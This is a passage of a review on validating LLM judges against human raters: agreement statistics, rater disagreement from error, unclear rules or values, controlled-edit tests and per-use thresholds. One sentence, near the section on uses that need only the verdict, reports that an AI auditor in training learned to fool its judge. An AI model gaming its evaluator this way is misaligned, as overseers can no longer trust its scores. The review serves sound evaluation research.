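For three of the five kinds of item in the study, people and models chose their reasons from a fixed list. If they judged an everyday action wrong, they ticked one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. On items about excuses, they chose the main point from these options: the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, or something was morally right or morally wrong.

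In one item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he answers, "No because I stole this car." All annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong".

Suppose the driver had said that he needn't pay cash because the car he stole has an electronic toll tag. The excuse would then be relevant, and a rater who checks relevance could accept it, but a judge that reacts to the theft would still reject it.

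This fault might barely lower agreement on a validation set. A judge could reject every excuse from someone who admits to wrongdoing but otherwise answer as people do. If one item in 50 combines an admission with a good excuse, the judge would match people on 98% of items. On a new set in which everyone admits to wrongdoing and half the excuses are good, it would match them on 50%.

Machidon and colleagues did not test variations like these, so the toll-booth item shows a difference in stated grounds, not a failure. But the difference recurs across the items about excuses, where annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%) and frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

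The table shows how closely reasons matched. For principles, it gives the Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both sides ticked divided by the number at least one side ticked. If one person ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and truthfulness, their overlap is one third. The last two rows give ordinary agreement on a single choice.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Between frontier models |
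|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday actions | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main point, excuses | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Main reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Two people overlap at only 0.265 on the same question, so an overlap of 0.235 between people and models is less alarming than it looks next to 88% agreement on verdicts. In every row, the overlap between people and models is 83% to 89% of the overlap between two people. The middle column also includes the open models, so it may understate how well the frontier models do.

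The consistent lean towards "morally wrong" is better evidence than the low overlap, because random differences between individuals would largely cancel out. But there were only five annotators, from a broadly Central European background, so part of the gap may be specific to them.

On at least one item, the difference in grounds led to different verdicts. A seller thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators agreed that he deserved it, but the frontier models rejected the claim. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models require a more formal entitlement than people do. How much this lowers a judge's agreement score depends on how many such items the validation set contains.

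The kappas in this study need some care. The frontier models have a kappa of 0.849 to 0.857 with the majority label, while the annotators have 0.755 with one another, so the models seem well ahead. Yet the underlying agreement is almost the same, at 0.883 to 0.889 for the models and 0.881 for the annotators. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement, as before, gives:

Models: (0.889 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857) ≈ 0.22

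Annotators: (0.881 − 0.755) / (1 − 0.755) ≈ 0.51

These chance levels, which are inferred from the reported figures, mean that the models' and annotators' kappas are not directly comparable. With the annotators' chance level, the models' kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77, nearly the same as the annotators'. Chance agreement near 0.5 is normal for questions with two answers. The models' lower chance level might come from pooling all five kinds of item, since a model would then get credit just for answering a question about excuses with one of the labels for excuses.

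### Editing an item to see whether the verdict changes

Researchers can also find out what a judge reacts to without asking for its reasons, by changing one thing in an item and running the judge again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality in question, and it should change after an edit that alters that quality. They measure the two conditions separately:

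S = share of quality-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier tests of judges measured only the first condition, for example by checking whether longer answers got higher scores. Neither score means much without the other. A judge that gives every item the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has an R of 1 but an S of 0.

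The quality they studied was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Take the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. An edit to its scope extends it to more cases, such as all basins. An edit to its strength deletes "may" or adds "substantially". Edits that should make no difference change only the format, register or clause order.

The experiment had four steps:

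1. One model wrote the edits.
2. A model from a different family checked that each edit changed only what the researchers intended.
3. Three people, who did not know which version was the original, decided whether the edit made the claim go further than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept 246 of 288 quality-changing edits and 96 of 190 quality-preserving ones.
4. Seven judges from other model families graded the claims. The researchers then set a cut-off for each judge at which its S was at least 0.90, so that they could compare values of R fairly.

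The judges were very steady when nothing important had changed (average S of 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed (average R of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093, but its S of 0.979 would have tied for first in a study that measured only steadiness.

Judges noticed changes in scope more often than changes in strength (0.383 against 0.262), and this held for all seven. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may" (R = 0.210). A judge with the same weakness could misjudge replies under a medical policy that forbids definite diagnoses, since a single hedge may decide whether a reply complies.

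An R of 0.319 doesn't mean that judges get two thirds of ordinary items wrong. The edits were deliberately small, and a judge with a coarse scale may detect an edit and still give the same grade. People also compared the two versions side by side, which is easier than grading each one separately, so a person doing the judges' task might score well below 1 too. Whether a claim exceeds its evidence is also a narrower question than whether an action is wrong.

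In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A judge may therefore agree with some of those votes without assessing how good the answers are.

Controlled edits suit normative items because people who disagree about a verdict may still agree about the effect of an edit. Two raters may disagree about whether a week of bad sleep excuses the man from his Saturday shift but agree that a broken leg would be a better excuse, so researchers could test the judge on a contested item without deciding which rater is right. On the airline item, they could change the booking to one the policy lets the agent cancel, which should change the verdict, or make the customer's goodbye ruder, which should not.

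Most of the evidence on ethical items concerns the first condition. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study of models that outscored people on an ethics dataset. In that study, rewording a scenario without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites later work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

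Kilov and colleagues also tested six models on unfamiliar cases. In their first experiment, about 590 people compared answers to 12 published scenarios, and no model did significantly worse than members of the public on any of five skills. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant details.

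Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The two experiments used different scenarios and raters, so the reversal has more than one possible cause. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and they had already been edited to remove most of the irrelevant detail. Either problem would make a validation set of such scenarios a poor guide to how a judge handles real conversations.

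### Judges that agree with one another

LLM judges can agree because they share a fault, such as misreading a policy in the same way. Their agreement therefore does not show that their verdicts are right, although researchers sometimes run several judges and treat agreement as a sign of this.

If LLM judges and people measured the same quality with independent noise, the correlation between a judge and a person should be √(J × H), where J is the average correlation between two judges and H is the average correlation between two people. A much lower figure means that the judges agree about something other than what people agree about.

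*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three correlations for 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula to the paper's figures.

| Quality | Between judges (J) | Between people (H) | Expected, judge and person | Actual, judge and person |
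|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.36 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.36 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.50 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did among themselves. But the judges' agreement with people was much lower than noise alone would explain. The gap was smaller on task quality, which involved constraints that anyone could check.

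Adding LLM judges would not close the gap. On linguistic acceptability, the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would correlate with one person at only 0.207 / √0.356, or about 0.35. A single additional person would do at least as well, and the average of many people would reach about 0.60.

None of these qualities is ethical and only one was checkable, so the study is weak evidence about where the boundary lies. Like the subjective qualities, ethical items have no answer that a rater can look up.

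Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found an even larger contrast in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study closer to normative questions. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three LLM judges compared its analyses with the Court's own and scored how comprehensively it handled each of four legal steps.

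On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' Spearman correlations with the students' average score were 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The study can't distinguish a bias that the judges share from noise in the students' scores. With an alpha of 0.09, the students' average is so noisy that, by the formulas for noise ceilings, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. Judges that agree with each other at 0.41 would reach about 0.31 if they measured exactly what the students did. This calculation is rough because it treats alpha as a correlation, but the actual average of 0.24 is not far below 0.31.

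The students' low alpha also exaggerates their disagreement. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were high, and alpha can be low when scores vary little, even if raters nearly agree. On conciseness, the judges were no more consistent than the students, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with the students' 0.11. Both groups gave the same ranking of the three prompts that Raina and colleagues were comparing. The judges' average scores were adequate for comparing the prompts, even though their scores for individual analyses were weak evidence of what the students thought.

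### Expert reasons as the standard

The court study also clearly shows that verdicts can reveal little about reasoning. GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's ruling correctly 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt, but always predicting a violation would have been correct 77% of the time. The analyses accompanying its correct predictions were hardly more comprehensive than those accompanying its incorrect ones.

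One response is to evaluate reasons directly. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for analysing 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each describes something a good analysis should include or avoid, such as considering a particular patient's interests, and has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

The criteria are meant not to favor any particular verdict. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong analyses that argued for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result suggests that people on opposite sides of a question can meet the same standard of reasoning.

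The thinking text that 14 models produced before their final answers satisfied, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. A test of whether the advice was acceptable would have missed most of this weakness in reasoning.

However, someone still has to decide whether an analysis meets each criterion. Two experts agreed on this with a kappa of 0.75. To do it at scale, *MoReBench* uses an LLM judge, which the researchers chose by its agreement with expert labels. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.775 on the group of responses it handled worst, but the researchers used another that scored 0.763 and cost about one eightieth as much. Expert criteria replace one large question about right and wrong with many smaller ones that are easier to check, but validation still depends on agreement with people.

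Zhu and Lazar dispute the benchmark's negative assessment of models. They argue that a model that leaves a consideration out of an open-ended answer may still be able to identify it. To test this, they asked models to write criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, criteria from three frontier models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had listed. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9 out of 100.

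Zhu and Lazar also judged 44% of the experts' criteria in the public set to be too specific. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. After they had the overly specific criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Rewriting the criteria both helps and weakens the argument. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty criteria and proposed new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, so the standard that models met had been changed by other models. The new criteria also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the criteria may have become so general that almost any sensible-sounding answer satisfies them.

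An existing test could help decide between these explanations. *MoReBench* had experts write deliberately poor, middling and good analyses, and the original criteria gave them significantly different scores. If the rewritten criteria still score the three levels differently, the higher scores are more credible. If they don't, the rewriting removed what made the criteria useful.

Even on the optimistic reading, the result provides little evidence about LLM judges. A model can list the considerations relevant to a promise and then reach a verdict without using them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

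It is also uncertain whether experts give better reasons than other people. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did not significantly outperform the public on any skill. But members of the public rated the answers, and they may not have recognised a philosopher's strengths. The researchers had also picked the best public answer to each scenario, and they had more answers from the public than from philosophers. The experiment does not rule out real expertise, but it gives no support for treating expert reasons as correct by default.

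Expert criteria are most useful for finding considerations that a judge overlooks. They are a weaker basis for a single validation score, because rewording the criteria moved the score by 18 points.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A model's explanation is also generated text, and it may have little to do with what produced the verdict. Machidon and colleagues accept this and treat the reasons in their study only as grounds the models express. In the court study, GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning was longer on average than its published analysis, and the provider's summary of that reasoning was sometimes empty. In *MoReBench*, scores for thinking text and final answers were only loosely correlated across models, at 0.21, or 0.47 after a correction for length.

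Sometimes a model's explanation doesn't fit its verdict. In a case about material sent to a prisoner in Türkiye, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly suggested an unlawful interference. That finding would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model went on to the next legal steps without concluding that there was one. *Position* (2026) reports that existing evaluations of models' moral justifications usually check features such as consistency and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

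Controlled edits can test a judge's stated reason. Suppose the driver at the toll booth instead says that he borrowed the car, which is as irrelevant to the toll as stealing it. If the judge rejected the first excuse because of the theft, it may accept this one. If it rejects both, "morally wrong" was probably a poor description of what the verdict depended on, and the judge may have rejected them for being irrelevant.

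People's explanations can be unreliable too, and people who agree on a verdict often give different reasons for it. One may object to a broken promise and another to the disrespect it shows, and neither is mistaken. If a judge had to give the same reasons as its raters, many of the raters would fail the same requirement. A fairer requirement is that the verdict should not depend on anything people on both sides of a question would dismiss as irrelevant. Researchers can test this by changing such details and checking whether the verdict changes, which doesn't require a list of approved reasons.

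### Uses that need only the verdict

A company that filters replies from one chatbot may not care why its judge flags them. If the company draws its validation items at random from the replies it will filter, and trusts the reference labels, agreement on the sample is a good estimate of agreement on the rest. This holds even if the judge relies on tone, as long as tone and violations keep occurring together. Testing why the judge flags replies would add cost and might not change the company's decision.

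The estimate no longer holds if the replies change, for instance because the company updates the chatbot. Haas and colleagues, quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, expect moral competence to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". That is plausible for high-stakes uses such as allocating organs for transplant, where a system will face cases that nobody thought to test. Testing this prediction would require checking whether judges with a high R stay more accurate on new kinds of items than judges that only had high initial agreement.

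A company could instead label a fresh sample whenever the chatbot changes. This is often cheaper than investigating a judge's reasons, and it works if changes are infrequent. It works less well when another model is being trained on the judge's verdicts. In the flight-booking study, a new sample at the end of training would have exposed the problem only after the AI auditor had learned to fool the judge.

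## Whether disagreement comes from error, unclear rules or values

The five views differ first on why human raters disagree. People who say that human agreement is not a ceiling assume that each item has one answer and that raters miss it by accident. People who treat the written policy as the standard expect raters to differ because some misread the policy or because it has a gap. The case for reproducing the spread of judgments depends on the differences being reasonable. People who use parity with a human rater as the standard take no position on the cause, so they would approve the same judge whichever explanation is right. The validity view depends least on why raters disagree, since a judge can react to the wrong features in every case.

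An agreement figure can't settle the matter, because different causes can produce exactly the same labels.

### The same figure from mistakes and from sincere views

Suppose every item is a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and each rater is independently right 60% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of people sincerely hold one view and 40% hold the other. Two people picked at random will both hold the majority view 36% of the time and both hold the minority view 16% of the time, so they also agree on 52% of items.

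When 60% of people give one answer to each item and 40% give another, a judge that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, whether the disagreement comes from mistakes or sincere views. The judge is correct on every item if the minority answers are mistakes, but if they are the sincere views of one group, people in that group never get the verdict they believe is right.

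Hiring more raters does not show whether disagreement comes from error or from values. In both cases, a thousand labels per item would split about 600 to 400, and three raters would be unanimous on 28% of items. An ambiguous policy can produce the same numbers if 60% of careful readers interpret a clause one way and 40% the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know which rater gave which label, or go back to the raters.

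### What each cause predicts

Five checks can help, and each source of disagreement predicts a different set of results.

| Check | Random mistakes | Unclear rule or missing context | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again | The answer often changes | The answer changes if the rater reads the rule or imagines the situation differently | The answer mostly stays the same |
| Track raters across items | No pair agrees much more than any other | Pairs who read a rule alike agree on the items it covers | Pairs who share a value agree wherever it matters |
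| Ask for reasons | Raters later reject their own reasons | Reasons cite different readings or assumed facts | Reasons cite different priorities, and raters stand by them |
| Let raters discuss | One side concedes | Raters find that they were answering different questions | The disagreement remains |
| Rewrite the rule | Little changes | Agreement rises | Opinions remain divided, even if people apply the new rule |

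In the 60/40 example, a rater who labels an item twice gives the same answer 52% of the time if they make random mistakes, and every time if they have a sincere view. Tracking raters across items distinguishes random mistakes from sincere disagreement just as clearly. With random mistakes, every pair of raters agrees on about 52% of items. If the same people make up the 60% on every item, 52% of pairs always agree and the other 48% never do.

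No single check is enough to tell whether disagreement comes from error, unclear rules or values. A rater who has misunderstood the task may give the same wrong answer twice and appear to hold a firm opinion. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) points out that raters also interpret guidelines differently as they gain experience, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. In a discussion, a hesitant rater may give in to a confident one without having been wrong.

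### Asking people the same moral question again

Researchers who build labelled datasets seldom retest their raters. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed papers on language processing and found that few report how often raters agree with themselves. The most useful evidence on ethical items comes from moral psychology.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make their earlier answers harder to remember.

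About half of the ratings (49%) changed. Most changes were of degree, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed was 8% on the most stable dilemma and 20% on the least stable.

People's two ratings of the same dilemma, made a week apart, correlated at 0.66 on average. Because this correlation compares people on a single dilemma, it estimates how much of the difference between them lasts. About two thirds of the variance lasted the week, and the other third was momentary. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that an earlier study also found a correlation of 0.66. That study first averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas. Averages should be steadier than single ratings, so the match is partly a coincidence.

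In a simple model, accidental answers that produce a 14% reversal rate explain little of the disagreement on an item that divides people 60 to 40. The model assumes that everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer by accident with probability e. People asked twice then contradict themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 14% when e is about 7.6%. Two people with the same view would also disagree 14% of the time. On the divided item, two random people disagree 48% of the time. Without accidental answers, the split would be about 62 to 38, and two people would still disagree 47% of the time.

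Accidents at this rate therefore explain almost none of the disagreement on a closely divided item, but on an easy item they could produce a 92 to 8 split among people who all hold the same view.

Some of the changes might have been deliberate changes of mind. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people a third time, and 241 gave usable answers. Those who had already crossed the midpoint of the rating scale on a dilemma were more likely to cross it again, which suggests that many had made a mistake and then corrected it, or had never made up their minds. Only 16% of people said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about 17% of the changes in ratings.

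On contested ethical items, these results mostly favour the view that a judge should reproduce the spread of human answers, because most of the difference between people lasts at least a week. They also partly support the view that human agreement is not a ceiling, since a person's single answer is a noisy record of even their own opinion. Both conclusions rest on artificial dilemmas and a sample that was about 95% British. Raters have to imagine more of the details in everyday items such as the cancelled Saturday shift, so their answers may be less stable.

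### Mistakes that raters recognise as their own

Asking raters for their reasons can show whether an answer was a mistake, not just whether they would change it on a retest. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences from MNLI, the dataset of implications and contradictions on which Claude 3 Sonnet had looked as good as a human. The annotators explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

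In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second sentence followed from the first, another thought it contradicted the first, and two chose neither. When the annotators later reviewed the explanations, those who had chosen implication and contradiction each rejected their own, but two others accepted the explanation for contradiction.

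Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Of the 878 labels they had given, counting each label once per item, 129 (15%) were no longer defended by anyone who had chosen them. Removing the rejected explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement relative to chance, measured as 1 − α, therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so admitted mistakes accounted for a little under a quarter of the original disagreement.

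Alpha rose further, to 0.69, when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. This increase is weaker evidence of error, because removing labels that other people reject raises agreement whether those labels were mistakes or minority readings. Even the mistakes that annotators admitted may include some changes of mind, because they reread their own explanations alongside everyone else's and may have been persuaded by a better argument.

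Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is closer to judging policy adherence than to judging ethics, because policy adherence also depends on what a text supports. On items like these, the study partly supports the view that human agreement does not limit how accurate a judge can be, since raters make errors that a good judge could avoid. But after the annotators had withdrawn their mistakes, the average item still had 1.5 different labels, so removing errors did not leave a single answer on every item. The items overstate how common this remaining disagreement is, because they came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement.

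Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether disagreement came from the item or the person. Their statistical model split the variation in whether one annotator accepted another's explanation into four parts. The variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between the annotators judging the explanations, 0.02 between the annotators who wrote them, and 0.23 for particular pairings of judge and writer. They concluded that several individual truths described the data better than one shared truth.

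The figures support this conclusion only weakly. The largest component shows that some annotators judged explanations more strictly than others, which is different from disagreeing about the right label. Groups of like-minded people would show up mainly in the pairings, which made up about a tenth of the total. Four annotators are also too few to estimate any of the differences between people precisely.

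Chew and colleagues warn that a stable pattern among annotators does not prove that several answers are right. Two annotators may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut, or because they know something the others don't. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites research on gang-related tweets in which experts from the communities involved drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. The experts might well have understood the tweets better, but a majority vote among ordinary crowd workers would have overruled them.

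### Agreement within and between groups

Researchers can compare agreement within groups of raters with agreement between groups. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) does this with four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same form.

Their method extends Cohen's kappa by pairing each rater in one city with raters in another. Because inconsistent raters will agree poorly with everybody, the researchers then correct the result for the agreement within each city:

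corrected agreement = κ between cities / √(κ within city 1 × κ within city 2)

A value near 1 means that the two cities differ only as much as the inconsistency within them would predict.

| Emotion | Cities | κ within each city | κ between cities | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
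| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City agreed about sadness almost as well across cities as within them. They hardly agreed about awe, even with people in their own city, as random mistakes or an unclear category would predict. They agreed moderately or well about contentment with people in their own city, but not at all with people in the other city. An LLM judge that learned to recognise contentment from the Kuala Lumpur labels could pass validation there and do no better than chance in Mexico City.

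The contentment result favours the view that the spread of judgments matters and that researchers must report it by group. It doesn't show that the groups saw different feelings in the faces, because raters in one city may have understood the word "contentment" differently. The raters were also judging facial expressions, which are not normative items.

For hate speech, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of raters. Average agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower, which the researchers attribute to culture. The gap is small in absolute terms, since the random groups averaged 0.81 (standard deviation 0.008) and the countries about 0.79. Culture affected some labels, but most of the disagreement came from individual differences, mistakes and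 unclear criteria. Some gaps were larger than the average, because English-speaking countries agreed with one another more than the other countries did.

These comparisons also matter for how researchers clean their data. Many methods estimate raters' competence from how often they match the consensus, then give more weight to those who score higher. *NUTMEG* (2025) argues that these methods can discard valid labels from minority groups because they treat disagreement as error. In the 60/40 example, they would rate everyone in the larger group as perfect and everyone in the smaller group as always wrong. Some could count a label from the smaller group as evidence for the opposite answer. *NUTMEG* instead models subpopulations of raters and aims to remove noise while keeping the differences between groups.

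### Strict raters, lenient raters and LLMs

Two raters can also disagree while ranking every comment in the same order, because one sets a higher bar for calling something hateful. Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate this bar separately from the comment. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to hate speech ratings from 11,143 people and nine LLMs. Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. For each step up the response scale, the model is:

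log odds of the higher response = comment − question − rater − step

The first term is how hateful the comment is. The others are how much the question, the rater and the point on the scale each add to the hatefulness needed for a higher response. Sachdeva and Boudol call the rater's term severity, although a rater with high severity flags fewer comments. If one rater has a 50% chance of giving the higher response, a rater whose severity is one unit lower has a 73% chance.

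All nine LLMs had lower severity than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. If they had been nine independent draws from the human pool, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 512. But LLMs are not independent of one another, which is a problem for parity because each LLM might pass as one more human rater, but replacing a whole panel with LLMs would raise the share of comments that count as hateful.

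Researchers could correct a difference in general severity by raising the cut-off, but the LLMs' severity also varied by question. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed for this variation, 30 of the 90 combinations of LLM and question differed significantly from what the LLM's general severity predicted. LLMs were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The researchers concluded from the largest disagreements that LLMs interpreted the more extreme questions literally and the general label broadly. Unclear wording explains this pattern better than different values do, because careful people could also disagree about how literally to take "genocide".

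Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, significantly so in 82 of 126 combinations. All nine LLMs had a lower bar for flagging comments about Muslims, and most had a higher bar for comments about gay people. Random mistakes would not run in the same direction across nearly 6,000 comments. Still, human ratings set the scale, so the results can't show who is right. For example, people may flag too few comments about Muslims, or LLMs may flag too many.

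The study's results on hate speech most clearly support the view that agreement does not show validity. The LLMs agreed with one another on the question about violence at an alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between their responses were out of order. It should take a more violent comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from the response below to "agree", and this did not hold throughout the scale for the LLMs. Four LLMs also became significantly less likely to flag comments when the researchers reversed the order of the questions. An agreement score would not reveal either problem.

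### Discussion and clearer rules

The remaining checks change the conditions under which people label. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let crowd workers discuss texts they had classified differently, and found that discussion can make answers more accurate. Whether a group resolved a case depended partly on why its members had disagreed and on how well they argued. If people still disagree after a poor discussion, that is therefore weak evidence that their values differ.

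In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured ambiguity, where individual raters are unsure about an item, separately from disagreement, where raters give different judgments. They added context to ambiguous items. For items with high disagreement, they had a new group discuss the case and write guidelines from the discussion. They tried this on ratings of word similarity and of the toxicity of online comments.

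| Change in the most affected tenth of items | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, after adding context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement, after adding guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

Context helped about equally on both tasks, but guidelines reduced disagreement only half as much on toxicity as on the other task. That would make sense if disagreement about toxicity depends more on values, though guidelines for toxicity may also just be harder to write. Most of the disagreement remained on both tasks. When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose slightly, by 3.5% on toxicity. Perhaps some raters who had been unsure now knew enough to take opposite sides.

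For a policy-adherence item, a clearer rule can reduce disagreement much more, as the detailed guidelines for hateful Twitter posts did. This favours treating the written policy as the standard, at least where someone can write guidelines that detailed. It also suggests checking whether an unclear rule caused the disagreement before concluding that raters hold different values.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) attributes some disagreement between annotators to their values. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 43% of the disputed posts, and the paper calls this a boundary between values. Annotators disagreed on 68% of posts labelled "offensive", 51% of those labelled "hate speech" and 36% of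 those labelled "normal".

Mistakes or different values could produce this pattern. "Offensive" is the middle category, so a rater who is off by one step can err in either direction, while the other two labels have only one neighbour each. A vague definition of hate speech would also concentrate disagreement at its boundary with "offensive". To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same annotators to relabel the disputed posts, first under the old definitions and then under more precise ones.

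If the precise definitions led the annotators to agree, a platform that removes hate speech but leaves offensive posts up would have a usable standard for its judge. Some annotators might still find a post hateful but label it "offensive" because the definition requires it. That label is right for a policy-adherence item, but on an ethical item the annotators still disagree and the labels no longer show it.

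## How much agreement a judge's use requires

Someone has to decide whether an LLM judge agrees with human raters well enough to use, whatever makes the raters disagree with each other. The five views also disagree on whether one level of agreement can validate a judge for every use. One level is enough if the standard is parity with a human rater. But people who start from the written policy care which way the judge errs, and people who want the spread of judgments leave the threshold to whoever uses the judge.

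LLM judges are commonly used to rank models, estimate how often a model breaks a policy, and block individual outputs. The same error can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

### Two judges and three uses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, and 50 of them (5%) break a policy. Judge P catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags about 48 (5%) of the other responses. Judge Q catches half of the violations but wrongly flags 25 responses.

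| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 50) | 45 | 25 |
| Compliant responses flagged (of 950) | 47.5 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Reported violation rate | 9.3% | 5.0% |

Judge P has the higher kappa, "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale even though the rarity of violations lowers kappa. But its estimate of the violation rate is nearly twice the true rate. Judge Q's estimate is exact because its 25 misses and 25 false flags cancel, which is partly luck. With the same error rates, Judge Q would estimate 7.4% for a model that breaks the policy 10% of the time.

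When a company uses the judge to block responses, errors never cancel, because blocking a compliant response doesn't make up for letting a violation through. Judge P would let 5 violations through and block 47.5 compliant responses, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. Judge Q would let 25 violations through and block 25 compliant responses. A website for children might prefer Judge P, and an airline whose customers need an answer might prefer Judge Q.

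Guerdan and colleagues therefore use a different measure for each purpose. For blocking, they measure the share of outputs on which the judge and the raters make the same decision, which here equals accuracy. For violation rates, they subtract the raters' rate from the judge's reported rate, which gives 4.3 percentage points for Judge P and 0 for Judge Q.

For ranking models, the judge's reported rate has to rise when the true rate rises. If the judge has the same error rates on every model, then:

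reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, is 0.85 for Judge P and 0.47 for Judge Q. If one model breaks the policy 5% of the time and another 10%, Judge P reports rates of 9.3% and 13.5%, and Judge Q reports 5.0% and 7.4%. Both judges rank the models correctly, but Judge P needs fewer responses to detect the difference, so it is better for a leaderboard. Without a correction, Judge Q is better for publishing the first model's violation rate, because its figure matches the true rate.

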